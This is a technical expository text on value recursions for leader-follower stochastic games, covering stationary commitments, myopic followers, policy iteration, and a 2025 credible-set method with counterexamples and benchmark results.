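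Shapley's proof uses the fact that if the entries of a zero-sum table change by at most d, its value changes by at most d. Leader-follower games don't have this property. Suppose the follower gets 5 from either of two actions, the first worth 1 to the leader and the second worth 0. The follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, so the leader gets 1. If the follower's payoff from the second action rises to 5.001, the follower switches and the leader gets 0. The leader's value drops by 1 however small the increase is.

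The follower's payoffs in a stage game include continuation values computed from v_F, so even a tiny error in v_F can change the follower's best response and make the leader's payoff jump. Discounting shrinks the error but does not prevent the jump, because an arbitrarily small error can cause it. The jump cannot occur in a zero-sum game, because whenever the follower is indifferent between two actions, the leader is too.

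Small errors in the leader's own continuation values cause only small errors in the leader's value. If v_F stays fixed, so does the set of best responses to each mix. Changing v_L by at most d then changes the leader's payoff from any mix by at most γ_L d, so the leader's maximum also changes by at most γ_L d.

The follower's value can still jump when the leader is indifferent between options. In another example by Bucarey and colleagues, with two states and both discount factors at 1/2, a fixed point exists and is also the best stationary commitment, but value iteration started from 0 does not converge to it. At the fixed point, the leader has two equally good options in the first state, each worth about 0.27 to the leader. The follower gets 1.46 under one option and 0.53 under the other. A tiny error in the values can switch the leader from the first option to the second, which changes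 the follower's value by 0.93 and disrupts the next iteration.

### Followers who ignore the future

The equations work if the follower's continuation value has no influence on the follower's choice. Bucarey and colleagues show that this is the case exactly when the follower is myopic, with a discount factor of 0, or the follower's action has no effect on the next state. In all other games, some continuation values are extreme enough to change the follower's choice.

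In these two kinds of games, the leader's value satisfies an equation of its own:

V(s) = max over x and b of Σ x(a) [ r_L(s, a, b) + γ_L Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ],

where b must maximise the follower's immediate payoff Σ x(a) r_F(s, a, b). Which b qualify depends on the mix x in state s and on nothing the leader does elsewhere. The leader therefore faces a Markov decision process in which each "action" consists of a mix and the follower's answer to it. The right-hand side is a contraction with factor γ_L, and its fixed point is the best stationary commitment from every state. If no payoff to the leader exceeds 1 and γ_L is 0.9, the error after n rounds is at most 20 × 0.9ⁿ, so 73 rounds bring it below 0.01.

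Conitzer's 2012 counterexample belongs to the second kind, because the players' actions don't affect its state transitions. The equation correctly gives the best stationary policy for this game, but a leader who can remember and threaten does arbitrarily better. A truly myopic follower ignores threats, so the leader loses nothing by using a stationary policy against one.

Fixed points also exist in zero-sum games and team games with a common discount factor. They exist in acyclic games too, where play never returns to a state it has left, because one can solve the states in reverse order. The centipede game is acyclic, so a fixed point of this kind need not be the best commitment. The equations sometimes work even when no theorem guarantees that they will. In one two-state game outside all these classes, value iteration converged quickly to the best stationary commitment.

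To test the equations on larger problems, Bucarey and colleagues simulated a defender and an attacker who both move around a network of locations. The defender sees where the attacker is but can't intervene before an attack, as with police at a demonstration or a high-risk football match. A quarter of the defender's moves fall short of their destination. For comparison, Bucarey and colleagues also computed one-shot policies, which treat each state as if the game ended there. The table shows the defender's payoff on networks of ten locations, averaged over all states, with a defender discount factor of 0.9.

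| Network | Myopic attacker: fixed point | Myopic attacker: one-shot policies | Attacker with discount factor 0.9: fixed point | Attacker with discount factor 0.9: one-shot policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 9.96 | 8.38 | −17.67 | 6.77 |
| Path | 9.07 | 6.69 | −14.10 | 4.94 |
| T-shape | 10.62 | 8.13 | −12.96 | 6.14 |

Against a myopic attacker, the fixed point is the best commitment, and planning ahead helps the defender. Against a patient attacker, it does much worse than the one-shot policies. The last column overstates the difference because Bucarey and colleagues computed it with an attacker who keeps playing the one-shot response, although a patient attacker might have a better reply to the defender's one-shot policy. The losses in the fixed-point column are accurate because the attacker there does best-respond.

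Value iteration converged in all of these tests. Bucarey and colleagues had seen the same in their 2018 experiments on security games and conjectured that the operator is a contraction for such games. Even if they are right, the patrol results show that a fixed point reached this way can give a bad policy.

The equations at least take little computation to solve. The solver for Vorobeychik and Singh's nonlinear program ran out of memory on these networks. Policy iteration was faster than value iteration on all of them. When the follower is myopic, policy iteration is also guaranteed never to lower the leader's values from one round to the next, and to converge to the values of the best commitment.

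When followers are myopic, the leader can also learn a good commitment without knowing the game in advance. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, consider one leader and several followers. Each follower maximises its immediate reward, and together they play a Nash equilibrium of the one-stage game that the leader's policy creates. The leader looks for the best policy given these responses.

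Zhong and colleagues use versions of least-squares value iteration, which estimates the values in each round by fitting a function to data. The algorithms can therefore be used when there are too many states for a table. When the leader can gather new experience, an optimistic version overrates choices about which it has little data, so that the leader tries them. When the leader has only a fixed set of past data, a pessimistic version underrates such choices, so that the leader doesn't rely on an estimate that is too high by chance. Zhong and colleagues prove that both versions are sample-efficient, which means they need only a moderate amount of data. As far as the researchers know, these were the first algorithms with such a guarantee for general-sum games with myopic followers. The proofs do not extend to followers who plan ahead.

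### Improving a policy against a farsighted follower

Kudo and Akimoto wanted a method for farsighted followers that gives a reasonable result even if no policy is best from every state. In an earlier version of their paper, they obtained a contraction by letting the leader announce a new stationary plan in every state. The follower believes each plan is permanent, so its response depends on the plan, not on any estimate of the values.

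The resulting values can be higher than any stationary commitment can achieve. Suppose again that the leader's discount factor is 1/8 in the game with the entry and final states. In the entry state, the leader announces "mild here, give in the final state", and the follower goes. In the final state, the leader announces "keep" instead. This earns the leader 1 + 1/8 × 16/7 = 9/7 from the entry state, whereas the best stationary commitment earns 5/7. The leader gains the difference only because the follower believes a promise that the leader then breaks. If one plan is optimal in every state, the leader never has to change it, and it is the best stationary commitment.

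Their main method avoids this by improving one stationary policy step by step. Suppose the current policy gives the leader V(s) from state s, and let f be a candidate for the next policy. Define

Q(s, f) = Σ f(a | s) [ r_L(s, a, b) + γ_L Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ],

where b is the follower's best response in state s to the whole of f. The improvement theorem says that if Q(s, f) is at least V(s) in every state, then f earns the leader at least Q(s, f) from every state, and so at least as much as the current policy.

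The proof applies the inequality repeatedly. V(s) is at most one stage's payoff under f plus the discounted V of the next state, and the same bound applies to that state's V. After n stages, the remaining V term has weight γ_Lⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Vorobeychik and Singh's false proof also replaced policies one stage at a time, but it kept the follower's earlier actions fixed, whereas here the follower responds to f from the start.

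The theorem yields the improvement that the stage-by-stage equations could not. In the two-state game with both discount factors at 1/2, let the current policy be "always mild, always keep", worth 0 from the entry state and 4 from the final one. Let the candidate be harsh in the entry state with probability 0.34. The follower now strictly prefers to go, so Q is −0.02 + 1/2 × 4 = 1.98 in the entry state and still 4 in the final state. The candidate passes the test and brings the leader within 0.02 of the value of the best stationary commitment.

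Since there may be no policy that is best from every state, Kudo and Akimoto aim for Pareto-optimality. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other stationary policy gives the leader at least as much from every state and more from some state. In the two-state game with an impatient leader, committing to keep and committing to give can both be part of a Pareto-optimal policy, one giving the leader more from the final state and the other more from the entry state. If any policies are best from every state, they are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. Sometimes no policy reaches a Pareto-optimal value exactly, because the leader's value jumps at a tie, but policies can always come as close as desired.

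The algorithm gives each state a positive weight. In each round it collects the candidates that pass the test and picks the one with the highest weighted sum of Q. The leader's value from each state never decreases from one round to the next, and these values converge.

They need not converge to a Pareto-optimal value. A candidate passes the test only if its gain in each state is at least γ_L times the expected gain in the next state. A policy that improves the value slightly in one state and greatly in the next can therefore fail, even if it is better in every state. Kudo and Akimoto prove that, for any other stationary policy, the smallest gain over the limit in any state is at most γ_L times the largest. With γ_L = 0.9, there could still be a policy that improves the value by 10 in one state and by 9 in all the others. The guarantee becomes weaker as the leader becomes more patient. Their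 proof that the limit is Pareto-optimal covers only the case where the leader's discount factor is 0.

They suggest restarting from a different policy when the algorithm gets stuck, and they give a sufficient condition for recognising a Pareto-optimal policy. Some Pareto-optimal policies don't meet this condition, so the algorithm may continue searching after it has found one.

Each round can also require a lot of computation. A single decision-maker can improve a policy one state at a time, but here a change in one state may alter the follower's response in all the others, so the leader has to search over whole policies. Kudo and Akimoto propose dividing the leader's policies into regions within which the follower's response stays the same, and searching each region separately. With two follower actions and twenty states, there could be over a million regions, though they expect far fewer.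 The leader must also know the transition probabilities and be able to compute the follower's best responses.

Kudo and Akimoto assume that the follower always has exactly one best response. Taken literally, this excludes almost every interesting game. If the follower's best response changes as the leader gradually changes its mix, the follower has more than one best response at the point of the switch, as at p = 1/2 in the leader-follower matrix from the first section. The improvement theorem still holds without the assumption, because its proof needs only a fixed rule for choosing among best responses.

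### Zero-sum games in which the leader limits the follower

The contraction can still hold when the order of moves matters. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2022) studies zero-sum games in which the leader's action restricts what the follower may do. Suppose two firms share a warehouse. The leader takes a share x and pays the follower x/2 in rent. The follower may fill a share y of the warehouse, up to the 1 − x that remains, and the leader pays the follower y for it. If the leader moves first, it takes the whole warehouse and pays 1/2. If the follower could move first, it would fill the warehouse and the leader would pay 1.

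With v(s) for the total that the leader expects to pay from state s, the recursion is

v(s) = min over x of max over allowed y of [ r(s, x, y) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, x, y) v(s′) ].

The set of allowed y depends on s and x but not on v. If two guesses at v differ by at most d, the follower's highest payoff against any given x differs by at most γd, and so does the leader's minimum over x. The right-hand side is therefore a contraction with factor γ. Ties among the follower's best responses cause no problem here, as in any zero-sum game.

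Goktas and colleagues assume that the payoffs are bounded, that payoffs and constraints vary continuously with the actions, and that the action sets are closed and bounded. The follower must also have at least one allowed action whatever the leader does. They don't need the payoffs to be convex in the leader's action and concave in the follower's, which the usual minimax theorem requires.

From these assumptions they conclude that the leader always has an optimal stationary policy, but this needs one more condition. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, the leader pays x + 2y, and the constraint is −xy ≥ 0. If x is positive, the follower must choose y = 0 and the leader pays x. If x is 0, the follower may choose y = 1 and the leader pays 2. The leader therefore wants the smallest positive x, which doesn't exist, so there is no optimal policy even though the game meets every assumption. The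 recursion still gives the right value, 0, if the greatest lower bound replaces the minimum. An optimal policy exists if the follower's set of allowed actions also varies continuously with x.

Goktas and colleagues apply the model to markets in which prices limit what buyers can afford and buyers may save part of their budget for later. With payoffs of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their bound guarantees that value iteration has an error below 0.01 after only 70 rounds. But each round requires solving a min-max problem in every state, which is NP-hard for arbitrary continuous payoffs. In the convex-concave case, the whole computation takes polynomial time.

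## The 2025 recursion over sets of possible follower behaviour

The stage-by-stage equations fail because the follower responds to the leader's whole policy, including stages that the leader has not yet solved. Dibangoye and colleagues therefore postpone the follower's decision. They build the leader's plan one stage at a time, keeping a list of everything the follower might have done so far, and identify which of these behaviours was the follower's best response only when the plan is complete.

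They published the method in December 2025. In their conclusion they write that it addresses "a longstanding open question on the applicability of Bellman-style recursion" to general-sum games with a leader and a follower, and they cite Shapley's 1953 paper for the question.

The 2025 paper begins with a local search that can miss a better policy. At each state and stage, the search replaces the leader's mix of actions with the best one that leaves the follower's value there unchanged. In the centipede game, it leaves the policy of always stopping as it is, because at each of the leader's moves, going on would pay the leader less than stopping and would also change the follower's value. But the leader earns only 1 by always stopping and would earn 2 by never stopping.

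### Who sees what, and for how long

Both players see the current state at every stage, but neither sees the other's actions. Each player therefore remembers the past states and their own past actions, which form a private history. The leader may randomise and may base every choice on this history. The follower's policy is deterministic, which doesn't lower the best payoff the follower can get, because some deterministic policy is always a best response to a fixed leader policy.

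These assumptions matter for Conitzer's 2012 counterexample, where the leader avoids a loss of M by threatening to punish the follower's earlier action. In the original game, the next state is the same whatever the follower does, so a leader who cannot see actions cannot tell whether to punish. Dibangoye and colleagues use a version in which the next state records the follower's action.

The recursion starts from a last stage, so endless games are cut off after ℓ stages. If no single payoff is larger than m and the discount factor is γ, everything after the cut is worth at most mγ^ℓ/(1 − γ). With m = 1 and γ = 0.9, a cut after 66 stages keeps this bound below 0.01.

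That figure bounds the change in payoffs for a given pair of policies, but the leader's equilibrium value can change by far more, because truncating the game may change the follower's best response. Suppose the follower chooses once between A, which gives the leader 1, and B, which gives the leader 0. The follower's payoffs from A and B differ only at stage 100, when B gives it an extra 1. In the infinite game, the follower picks B and the leader gets 0. If the game stops after 66 stages, the follower is indifferent, the tie is broken in the leader's favour, and the computed value is 1.

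### Occupancy states and credible sets

An occupancy state is a probability distribution over the current state and both private histories. It describes what an outsider would believe who knew both players' policies up to now but had not watched the game. Suppose the current occupancy state is o, the leader uses a decision rule δ_L that gives a mix for each private history, and the follower uses a rule δ_F. The next occupancy state is then

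o′(s′, h_L a s′, h_F b s′) = o(s, h_L, h_F) · δ_L(a | h_L) · δ_F(b | h_F) · p(s′ | s, a, b),

where h_L and h_F are the histories so far, and a and b are the new actions. All the randomness is inside the distribution, so once both rules are fixed there is only one possible next occupancy state. The histories contain every past state and action, so the occupancy state also determines each player's expected payoff so far. Write ρ_L(o) for the leader's and ρ_F(o) for the follower's.

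The leader chooses only δ_L, so Dibangoye and colleagues define a credible set as all the occupancy states that are possible given the leader's choices so far, one for each way the follower may have acted. When the leader adds a rule δ_L to the plan, the current credible set c is replaced by T(c, δ_L), which contains every occupancy state that some follower rule can produce from some member of c. This update is also deterministic.

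A credible set contains follower behaviour that may turn out to be a mistake, because whether the follower was right to pass up a payoff depends on what the leader does later.

The leader collects nothing along the way. At the end, the follower picks the member of the final set with the highest ρ_F, with ties broken in the leader's favour, and the leader receives

R(c) = max { ρ_L(o) : o in c, and no member of c has a higher ρ_F }.

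### The centipede game again

The leader has three deterministic plans in the centipede game. In the table, each member of a credible set consists of a position and the payoffs so far, with the leader's payoff listed first.

| Leader's plan | Credible set after move 2 | Final credible set | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at move 1 | ended (1, 0) | ended (1, 0) | 1 |
| Go on, then stop at move 3 | ended (0, 2); at move 3 (0, 0) | ended (0, 2); ended (3, 1) | 0 |
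| Never stop | ended (0, 2); at move 3 (0, 0) | ended (0, 2); ended (2, 4) | 2 |

From each final set, the follower picks the member with the higher second payoff.

The second and third plans share a credible set until move 3. Backward induction applied to move 3 alone selects stopping. But the credible set also contains the possibility that the follower has already stopped and taken 2. Stopping at move 3 would make that earlier stop the follower's best choice, so from this set stopping is worth 0 and going on is worth 2. The set therefore has value 2, and the value at the start is the larger of 1 and 2, which is 2.

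If the leader stops at move 3 with probability q, the final set still contains (0, 2), and its other member is the average (2 + q, 4 − 3q). As before, the best choice is q = 2/3, which gives the leader 8/3. With any higher q, the follower picks (0, 2) and the leader gets 0.

### The Bellman equation

Write v_t(c) for the most the leader can get by completing the plan well from credible set c at stage t. After the last stage v_ℓ(c) = R(c), and before it

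v_t(c) = max over δ_L of v_{t+1}(T(c, δ_L)).

Dibangoye and colleagues prove this by splitting one maximisation over the whole rest of the plan into a maximisation over the next rule and another over everything after it. The proof is correct, but it uses nothing about followers or best responses, and the same split works for any quantity that depends on a sequence of choices.

They also prove that the new problem is a "lossless reduction" of the game, meaning that every leader policy keeps its value, the equilibria correspond, and the leader gains no information or options. This follows almost directly from the definitions if one keeps all members of each credible set, since the leader makes the same choices in both problems.

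The idea of using a whole decision rule as a single action predates the 2025 recursion. *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Kartik and Nayyar, 2019) uses "prescriptions", which map a player's private information to actions, to build a dynamic program for zero-sum games.

A recursion saves work when different beginnings lead to the same state, as in Bellman's gold-mine example, because one then has to solve the rest only once. Full credible sets offer no such saving. Their members record the leader's past actions, so they reveal the probability of each leader action after every history that can occur. Two partial plans therefore lead to the same set only if they differ solely after histories that cannot occur.

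A full credible set is therefore the leader's partial plan in another form, and the recursion over such sets is a search over plans. With two actions and two states, the leader has 32 deterministic plans for two stages, about two million for three and 2^85 for four. To do better than this search, the method has to merge partial plans or skip most of them. Dibangoye and colleagues try to merge them with a filter and to skip most of them by sampling, and they justify the sampling with a continuity theorem.

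### What the filter can merge

The filter first groups the members of a credible set by their probabilities for the current state. It then removes any member that is worse than another in the same group for one player and no better for the other. If several members have the same pair of payoffs, it keeps one.

This is safe if the leader's policy is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the stage. Then, if two members have the same state probabilities, whatever the leader and the follower do next adds the same amounts to both, so the one that is behind cannot catch up.

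For example, in the second state of Conitzer's original game, the credible set contains (−M, ε), from a follower who played L, and (0, 0), from one who played R. The filter keeps both because each is better for one player. A leader without memory can only add the same amount to each, so the follower prefers the first and the leader loses M. This is the correct value for such a leader.

For Markov leaders, each member reduces to a list of state probabilities and the two players' payoffs so far. Different partial plans can produce the same list, so the recursion can merge them. Promised values don't help here because a leader without memory cannot keep different promises for different routes to the same state.

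A leader with memory can treat those followers differently, and the proof does not cover this case. The appendix theorem on repeated filtering assumes a fixed Markov policy, and its main step requires the future to be independent of past histories. But the main text uses the filter to define the reduction for every kind of leader.

For leaders with memory, the filter can give a wrong answer. In the following game, chance leads to state u with probability 0.7 and to state d with probability 0.3. The follower then chooses A or B, and the next state shows which. After that, play always reaches a state m, where the leader may fine the follower any amount up to 1.5 at no cost to the leader. The payoffs before the fine are as follows, with the leader's first and without discounting:

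| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| After u | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| After d | 0, 0 | 10, −2 |

The leader would like the follower to play A after u and B after d. A penalty of 1 is enough to deter B after u. But the follower loses 2 by playing B after d, and the largest possible penalty for A is 1.5, so no threat can make the follower play B there. The leader can get at most 0.

When play reaches m, the credible set has four members. The last column shows the follower's payoff if the leader imposes a fine of 1.5 on B after u and on A after d.

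| Follower's choice after u and after d | Leader's average | Follower's average before fines | Follower's average after fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| B, A | −0.7 | 0.7 | −0.80 |
| A, B | 3 | −0.6 | −0.60 |
| B, B | 2.3 | 0.1 | −0.95 |

All four members are in state m, and (B, B) is better than (A, A) for both players before the fines, so the filter removes (A, A). Among the remaining three, the follower's best choice after the fines is (A, B), and the recursion gives the leader 3. But the real follower can still choose (A, A), in which case it loses only 0.45 and the leader gets 0.

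Filtering the final set once is harmless for any leader, because no later choice can help a member the filter has removed. Filtering earlier causes the problem, which Dibangoye and colleagues seem to avoid in practice. They describe a version of their algorithm for Markov leaders and write that this restriction makes filtering by state possible, so the version for leaders with memory presumably runs without the filter. But in that case, its credible sets are again partial plans in another form.

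### Continuity and its failure at ties

When the leader can randomise, there are infinitely many credible sets, so an algorithm can examine only a sample of them. According to the continuity theorem, a small change in the credible set changes v_t only slightly, which is supposed to justify the sampling.

Dibangoye and colleagues measure the distance between two occupancy states by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities. Two credible sets are within Hausdorff distance d of each other if every member of each set is within d of some member of the other.

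The centipede game is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. If endings at different moves count as different states, the filter keeps both members of the final set. When the leader stops at move 3 with probability 2/3, the final set is worth 8/3. If that probability is 0.67, the follower would get only 1.99 by going on, so the follower stops at move 2 and the set is worth 0. The two sets are less than 0.007 apart. Moving the probability closer to 2/3 from above makes the distance as small as desired, but the value still drops from 8/3 to 0.

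The first lemma correctly shows that if two sets are close, the highest values a continuous function takes on them are also close. The mistake is in the proof of the next lemma, which assumes that the members with the highest values are close too. In the centipede game, the follower's highest payoff is 2 in both sets, but the member that gives it changes from "go on" to "stop at move 2".

The same kind of jump breaks the contraction in the stage-by-stage equations. Using a larger state does not remove the jump, because it comes from the follower's choice between nearly equal options. A bonus for randomising, like the one Zhang and Zhou give the follower in stopping games, might make the theorem hold, but only for a follower who responds approximately optimally.

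Continuity does hold in one direction. If a sequence of full credible sets approaches a limit, the value of the limit is at least as high as the limit of the values, because any new tie is broken in the leader's favour. This ensures that the leader has a best decision rule in the Bellman equation.

The part of the theorem that describes the shape of the value function is sound. Once the rest of the leader's plan and the follower's reply to it are fixed, both players' total payoffs are linear in the occupancy state, because they are averages over the histories it contains. Each way of completing the plan can therefore be stored as a finite list of pairs of linear functions, with one pair for each possible reply. The first function in a pair gives the leader's future payoff, and the second gives the follower's.

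### Sampling credible sets

The algorithm adapts point-based value iteration, a method developed for single decision-makers who cannot fully observe the state. It stores solutions for a sample of situations instead of all of them.

The sample grows forwards from the start of the game. For each credible set already in the sample, the algorithm draws a random decision rule for the leader and random actions for the follower after each private history. It then computes the resulting occupancy states and keeps those that differ enough from the ones it already has. This step can miss the follower's best response, and a set that lacks it may make the leader's plan look better than it is.

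The algorithm then works backwards from the last stage. For each sampled set, it solves a mixed-integer linear program for each pairing of a member o with a stored way of completing the plan, so a set with five members and ten stored completions requires fifty programs. Each program finds the decision rule that earns the leader the most, provided that the follower does at least as well from o as from any other member of the set. As in Vorobeychik and Singh's program, binary variables pick the follower's actions.

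The best of these solutions gives a new list of linear functions. To limit the growth, the algorithm discards lists that are not the best for any sampled set. It also discards sets whose values the remaining lists already approximate well. Each stored function points to the ones it came from at the next stage, so the leader can recover the whole policy by following the pointers from the start.

Dibangoye and colleagues also state an error bound. Let σ be the largest distance from any credible set to the nearest one in the sample. According to their theorem, the leader loses at most

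2mσ/(1 − γ)² · [1 + ℓγ^(ℓ+1) − (ℓ+1)γ^ℓ]

compared with the best policy. With payoffs of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and ten stages, this is about 60σ, so a guaranteed loss of at most 0.1 requires σ to be below about 0.0017. If the leader's plan had only one unknown probability, a sample this dense would need about 600 sets. Two independent probabilities would take roughly 360,000.

The proof of the bound has a gap, again because of the follower. It adds up, over the stages, how much better the optimal choices are than the computed policy. To bound the sum, it needs to show that at a sampled occupancy state, no other pair of choices is better for the leader than the computed pair. This is true for a planner who controls both players and has picked the best pair, but a leader picks only the leader's part of the pair. The optimal plan may pair the leader's rule with a reply that the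 follower would refuse at the sampled state, even if that state is very close to the true one. The published derivation replaces the optimal choices with the computed ones at this step, which hides the problem.

In the game that violated Vorobeychik and Singh's rounding bound, the leader gets 1 by playing U with probability exactly 1/3, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each follower action leads to a different state, and add a second stage without payoffs. If the sample contains the sets for every probability that is a multiple of 0.01, every sampled set has value 0. An estimate based on the nearest sampled set is then 0 everywhere, and a leader who relies on it may lose the full 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound allows a loss of only 0.11.

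The mixed-integer program would find the solution in this game because it treats the probability as a continuous variable and can set it to exactly 1/3. So the algorithm may do much better than the theorem's nearest-set estimates, but the theorem does not show by how much.

### Credible sets and promised values

Promised values solve the same problem as credible sets, but they concern the future rather than the past. In the centipede game, a leader who uses promises reaches move 3 having promised the follower at least 2, while a leader who uses credible sets reaches it with a record that the follower could have stopped and taken 2. The promise takes one number, while the credible set needs an entry for every way the follower may have behaved.

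Which of them the leader needs depends on what the players can observe and on what the leader can remember.

| Situation | What is enough for an exact recursion |
|---|---|
| Both players see all past actions | The current state and one promised value |
| Actions stay hidden, and the leader's plan depends only on the states so far | The current state and one promised value |
| Actions stay hidden, and the leader's plan also depends on the leader's own past actions | Full credible sets; one promised value is not enough in general |
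| The leader's plan depends only on the current state and the stage | Filtered credible sets |

In the first situation, the promised-value recursion also works for discounted games that never end. Using credible sets requires a last stage and a much larger state, with no benefit to the leader.

The second situation is closer to the model of Dibangoye and colleagues. The leader cannot see the follower's action, but can make a promise w′(s′) for each possible next state s′. The constraint that keeps the follower from deviating is otherwise the same as with public actions. One number for each s′ is enough, for the same reason as with the employer who sees only success or failure. The leader's future behaviour depends only on the states, so once s′ has occurred, a follower who deviated has the same prospects as one who obeyed.

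The leader can sometimes gain by remembering its own past actions as well as the states. Suppose the leader and the follower each secretly pick heads or tails, the leader by tossing a fair coin, and the next state shows only whether the picks matched. Because the coin is fair, the leader can't infer anything about the follower's pick from that state alone. If the leader also remembers the toss, it can work out the follower's pick and punish the follower for choosing the wrong one.

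A single promise may then no longer be enough. Suppose the next state indicates correctly whether there was a match only 90% of the time, and it indicates a match. A follower who picked heads now thinks the leader's coin probably came up heads, while a follower who picked tails thinks it was probably tails. If the leader's later behaviour depends on the coin, the two followers expect different things from the same plan and may want to act differently. The leader cannot be sure which of them is playing. The full credible sets can deal with this because they keep the follower's private history, but the recursion cannot merge them.

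The construction helps most with the last row of the table. A Markov leader must use the same mix of actions at a state whatever route led there, so that mix has to balance its effects on all the follower's earlier decisions at once. The filtered sets keep what is needed for this and drop the rest. They can still become very large, which is expected because Letchford and colleagues had shown that finding the best memoryless commitment is NP-hard.

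### Was the question open?

Shapley's 1953 paper posed and solved the problem only for zero-sum games with simultaneous moves. The question that Dibangoye and colleagues trace back to that paper arose later, when others tried to extend the recursion to games with commitment.

Goktas and colleagues proved that a recursion works for zero-sum games in which the leader moves first. The difficulty arises when a game has both a leader and general-sum payoffs, a case that several researchers regarded as unsolved. Staňková and De Schutter wrote in 2011 that stochastic games in which the leader commits to a closed-loop rule remained a challenge. Bucarey and colleagues found that dynamic programming does not always lead to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Kudo and Akimoto (2025) noted in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* that existing value-iteration and policy-gradient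 methods still do not guarantee that the leader's policy improves from one step to the next.

The last two of these works are about stationary policies, for which the current state alone is too little information. Recursions for general-sum commitment that let the leader use a richer state have existed since Kydland and Prescott's 1980 work on taxation, and are now textbook material. QuantEcon's *Stackelberg Plans*, a lecture with code, applies dynamic programming to a leader who settles every future decision at time 0 while the follower looks ahead. It covers linear-quadratic models, in which the equations of motion are linear and the payoffs quadratic.

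In computer science, Letchford and colleagues computed approximately optimal commitments in general-sum stochastic games in 2012, for leaders who can send signals. The paper by Dibangoye and colleagues cites neither this work nor any of the research on promised values that began with Kydland and Prescott. Their recursion is one of several for leaders who commit, and the paper does not compare it with those that use promised values.

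## Tests, computational hardness and sensitivity to ties, 2025 and 2026

Dibangoye and colleagues tested two versions of their credible-set algorithm, one for a leader who remembers the past and one for a leader whose policy depends only on the state and the stage. They compared both with four other methods on five small games and gave each run ten minutes.

Two of the other methods work backwards through the game. The first is the local search that misses the better policy in the centipede game, and the second is a simpler variant that treats the follower as myopic. The remaining two put every complete plan of both players into one large table. One solves a linear program for each follower plan, and the other solves a single mixed-integer program.

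### The five games

- **Centipede.** The game has as many moves as the horizon, and payoffs grow as play goes on.
- **Matching.** This is a repeating version of Conitzer's 2012 counterexample, in which the follower can cost the leader 1,000.
- **Tiger.** Both players see which of two doors hides a tiger, and each chooses a door to open. The tiger's position changes at random after every stage.
- **Broadcast channel.** The players share a channel, and both earn 1 whenever exactly one of them transmits.
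- **Patrolling.** A defender and an attacker move around a network of targets, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

The table shows the leader's value at horizon 6, the longest in the main results, with the run time in seconds.

| Game | Backward induction | Myopic variant | Credible sets, without memory | Credible sets, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 1 (0.17) | 1 (0.13) | 4.67 (0.11) | 4.67 (3.68) |
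| Matching | −2,000 (0.03) | −2,000 (0.03) | −2,000 (0.03) | 0 (0.03) |
| Tiger | 120 (0.20) | 120 (0.10) | 120 (0.30) | 120 (0.45) |
| Broadcast channel | 5.93 (0.09) | 5.93 (0.08) | 5.93 (0.59) | 5.93 (208.6) |
| Patrolling | 0 (0.14) | 0 (0.26) | 0 (4.0) | 0 (66.23) |

The linear and mixed-integer programs are missing because they ran out of time. They solved all five games at horizon 1, only centipede and tiger at horizon 2, and none at horizon 3. In the matching game, each player has 512 deterministic plans for two stages and 2^73 for three.

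Most of those plans differ only in what they prescribe after histories that cannot occur. The three-stage centipede game needs three leader plans and two follower plans, but Dibangoye and colleagues count 2^73 plans per player there too. The time-outs therefore result more from this way of writing the game down than from linear programming.

### What the tests show

The players have the same payoffs in tiger and the broadcast channel, and opposite payoffs in patrolling. The current state is enough for optimal play in all three games, so every method finds the same value. Tiger is especially easy because the players can see the tiger. These games can reveal a programming error, but they can't show that credible sets are useful. Remembering the past only adds computing time, and in the broadcast channel the version with memory took over 2,000 times as long as backward induction.

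The centipede result is easy to check by hand. Suppose each later pair of moves adds 2 to both players' payoffs, so that stopping at move 5 gives the leader 5 and the follower 3, and stopping at move 6 gives them 4 and 6. The follower can stop at move 4 and get 4. If the leader stops at move 5 with probability q, the follower expects 6 − 3q from continuing, which is at least 4 as long as q is at most 2/3. The leader then gets 4 + q, or 4.67 at q = 2/3. Under backward induction, the leader stops at once and gets 1. Memory doesn't help, because only one history leads to each move.

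Matching is the only one of the five games in which memory matters. A leader without memory loses 1,000 every three stages. According to the benchmark's description, the state after the follower's choice records that choice, so a leader who could punish in that state would need no memory. The results suggest that the leader cannot punish until one stage later, in a state that both choices lead to. This would also explain why even a leader with memory loses 1,000 at horizons 1 and 2.

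Longer runs reached 15 stages in the matching game, 10 in centipede and 8 in tiger. With memory, the run time rose steeply as the horizon grew, from 3.6 to 208.6 seconds between horizons 5 and 6 in the broadcast channel and from 3.94 to 83.42 seconds between horizons 7 and 8 in tiger. By contrast, approximating an endless game with a discount factor of 0.9 to within 0.01 required 66 stages in the earlier example.

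The longer centipede runs also contain an error. The version with memory returns 7 at horizon 8 and 9 at horizon 10, while the version without memory returns 6.67 and 8.67. If the payoffs continue in the same pattern, the lower figures are correct. The leader would get 7 by always stopping at move 7, but the follower would then get only 5 and would rather stop at move 6 and get 6. An algorithm whose sample omits that option would return 7.

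Dibangoye and colleagues saw a similar problem when they varied the sample size at horizon 4. Adding follower behaviours to a credible set generally improved the estimates in centipede and matching. But in patrolling, adding more credible sets led the version with memory to overestimate the leader's value. A reported value is therefore not a guarantee until someone has computed the follower's true best response to the policy.

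### From a route through a network to a game

Dibangoye and colleagues also proved that finding the best deterministic policy for a leader without memory is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once. For example, if a network has three points, A, B and C, with roads from B to A and from B to C but none between A and C, no such route starts at B.

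The network can be turned into a decision process in which a traveller starts at B, makes three moves, and earns 1 for leaving A, 4 for leaving B and 16 for leaving C. The total is 21 only if the traveller leaves each point once. With n points, the rewards are powers of n + 1, so the digits of the total in base n + 1 count the departures from each point. The largest possible total is easy to compute with the Bellman equation, but finding a policy worth exactly 21 is as hard as finding the route.

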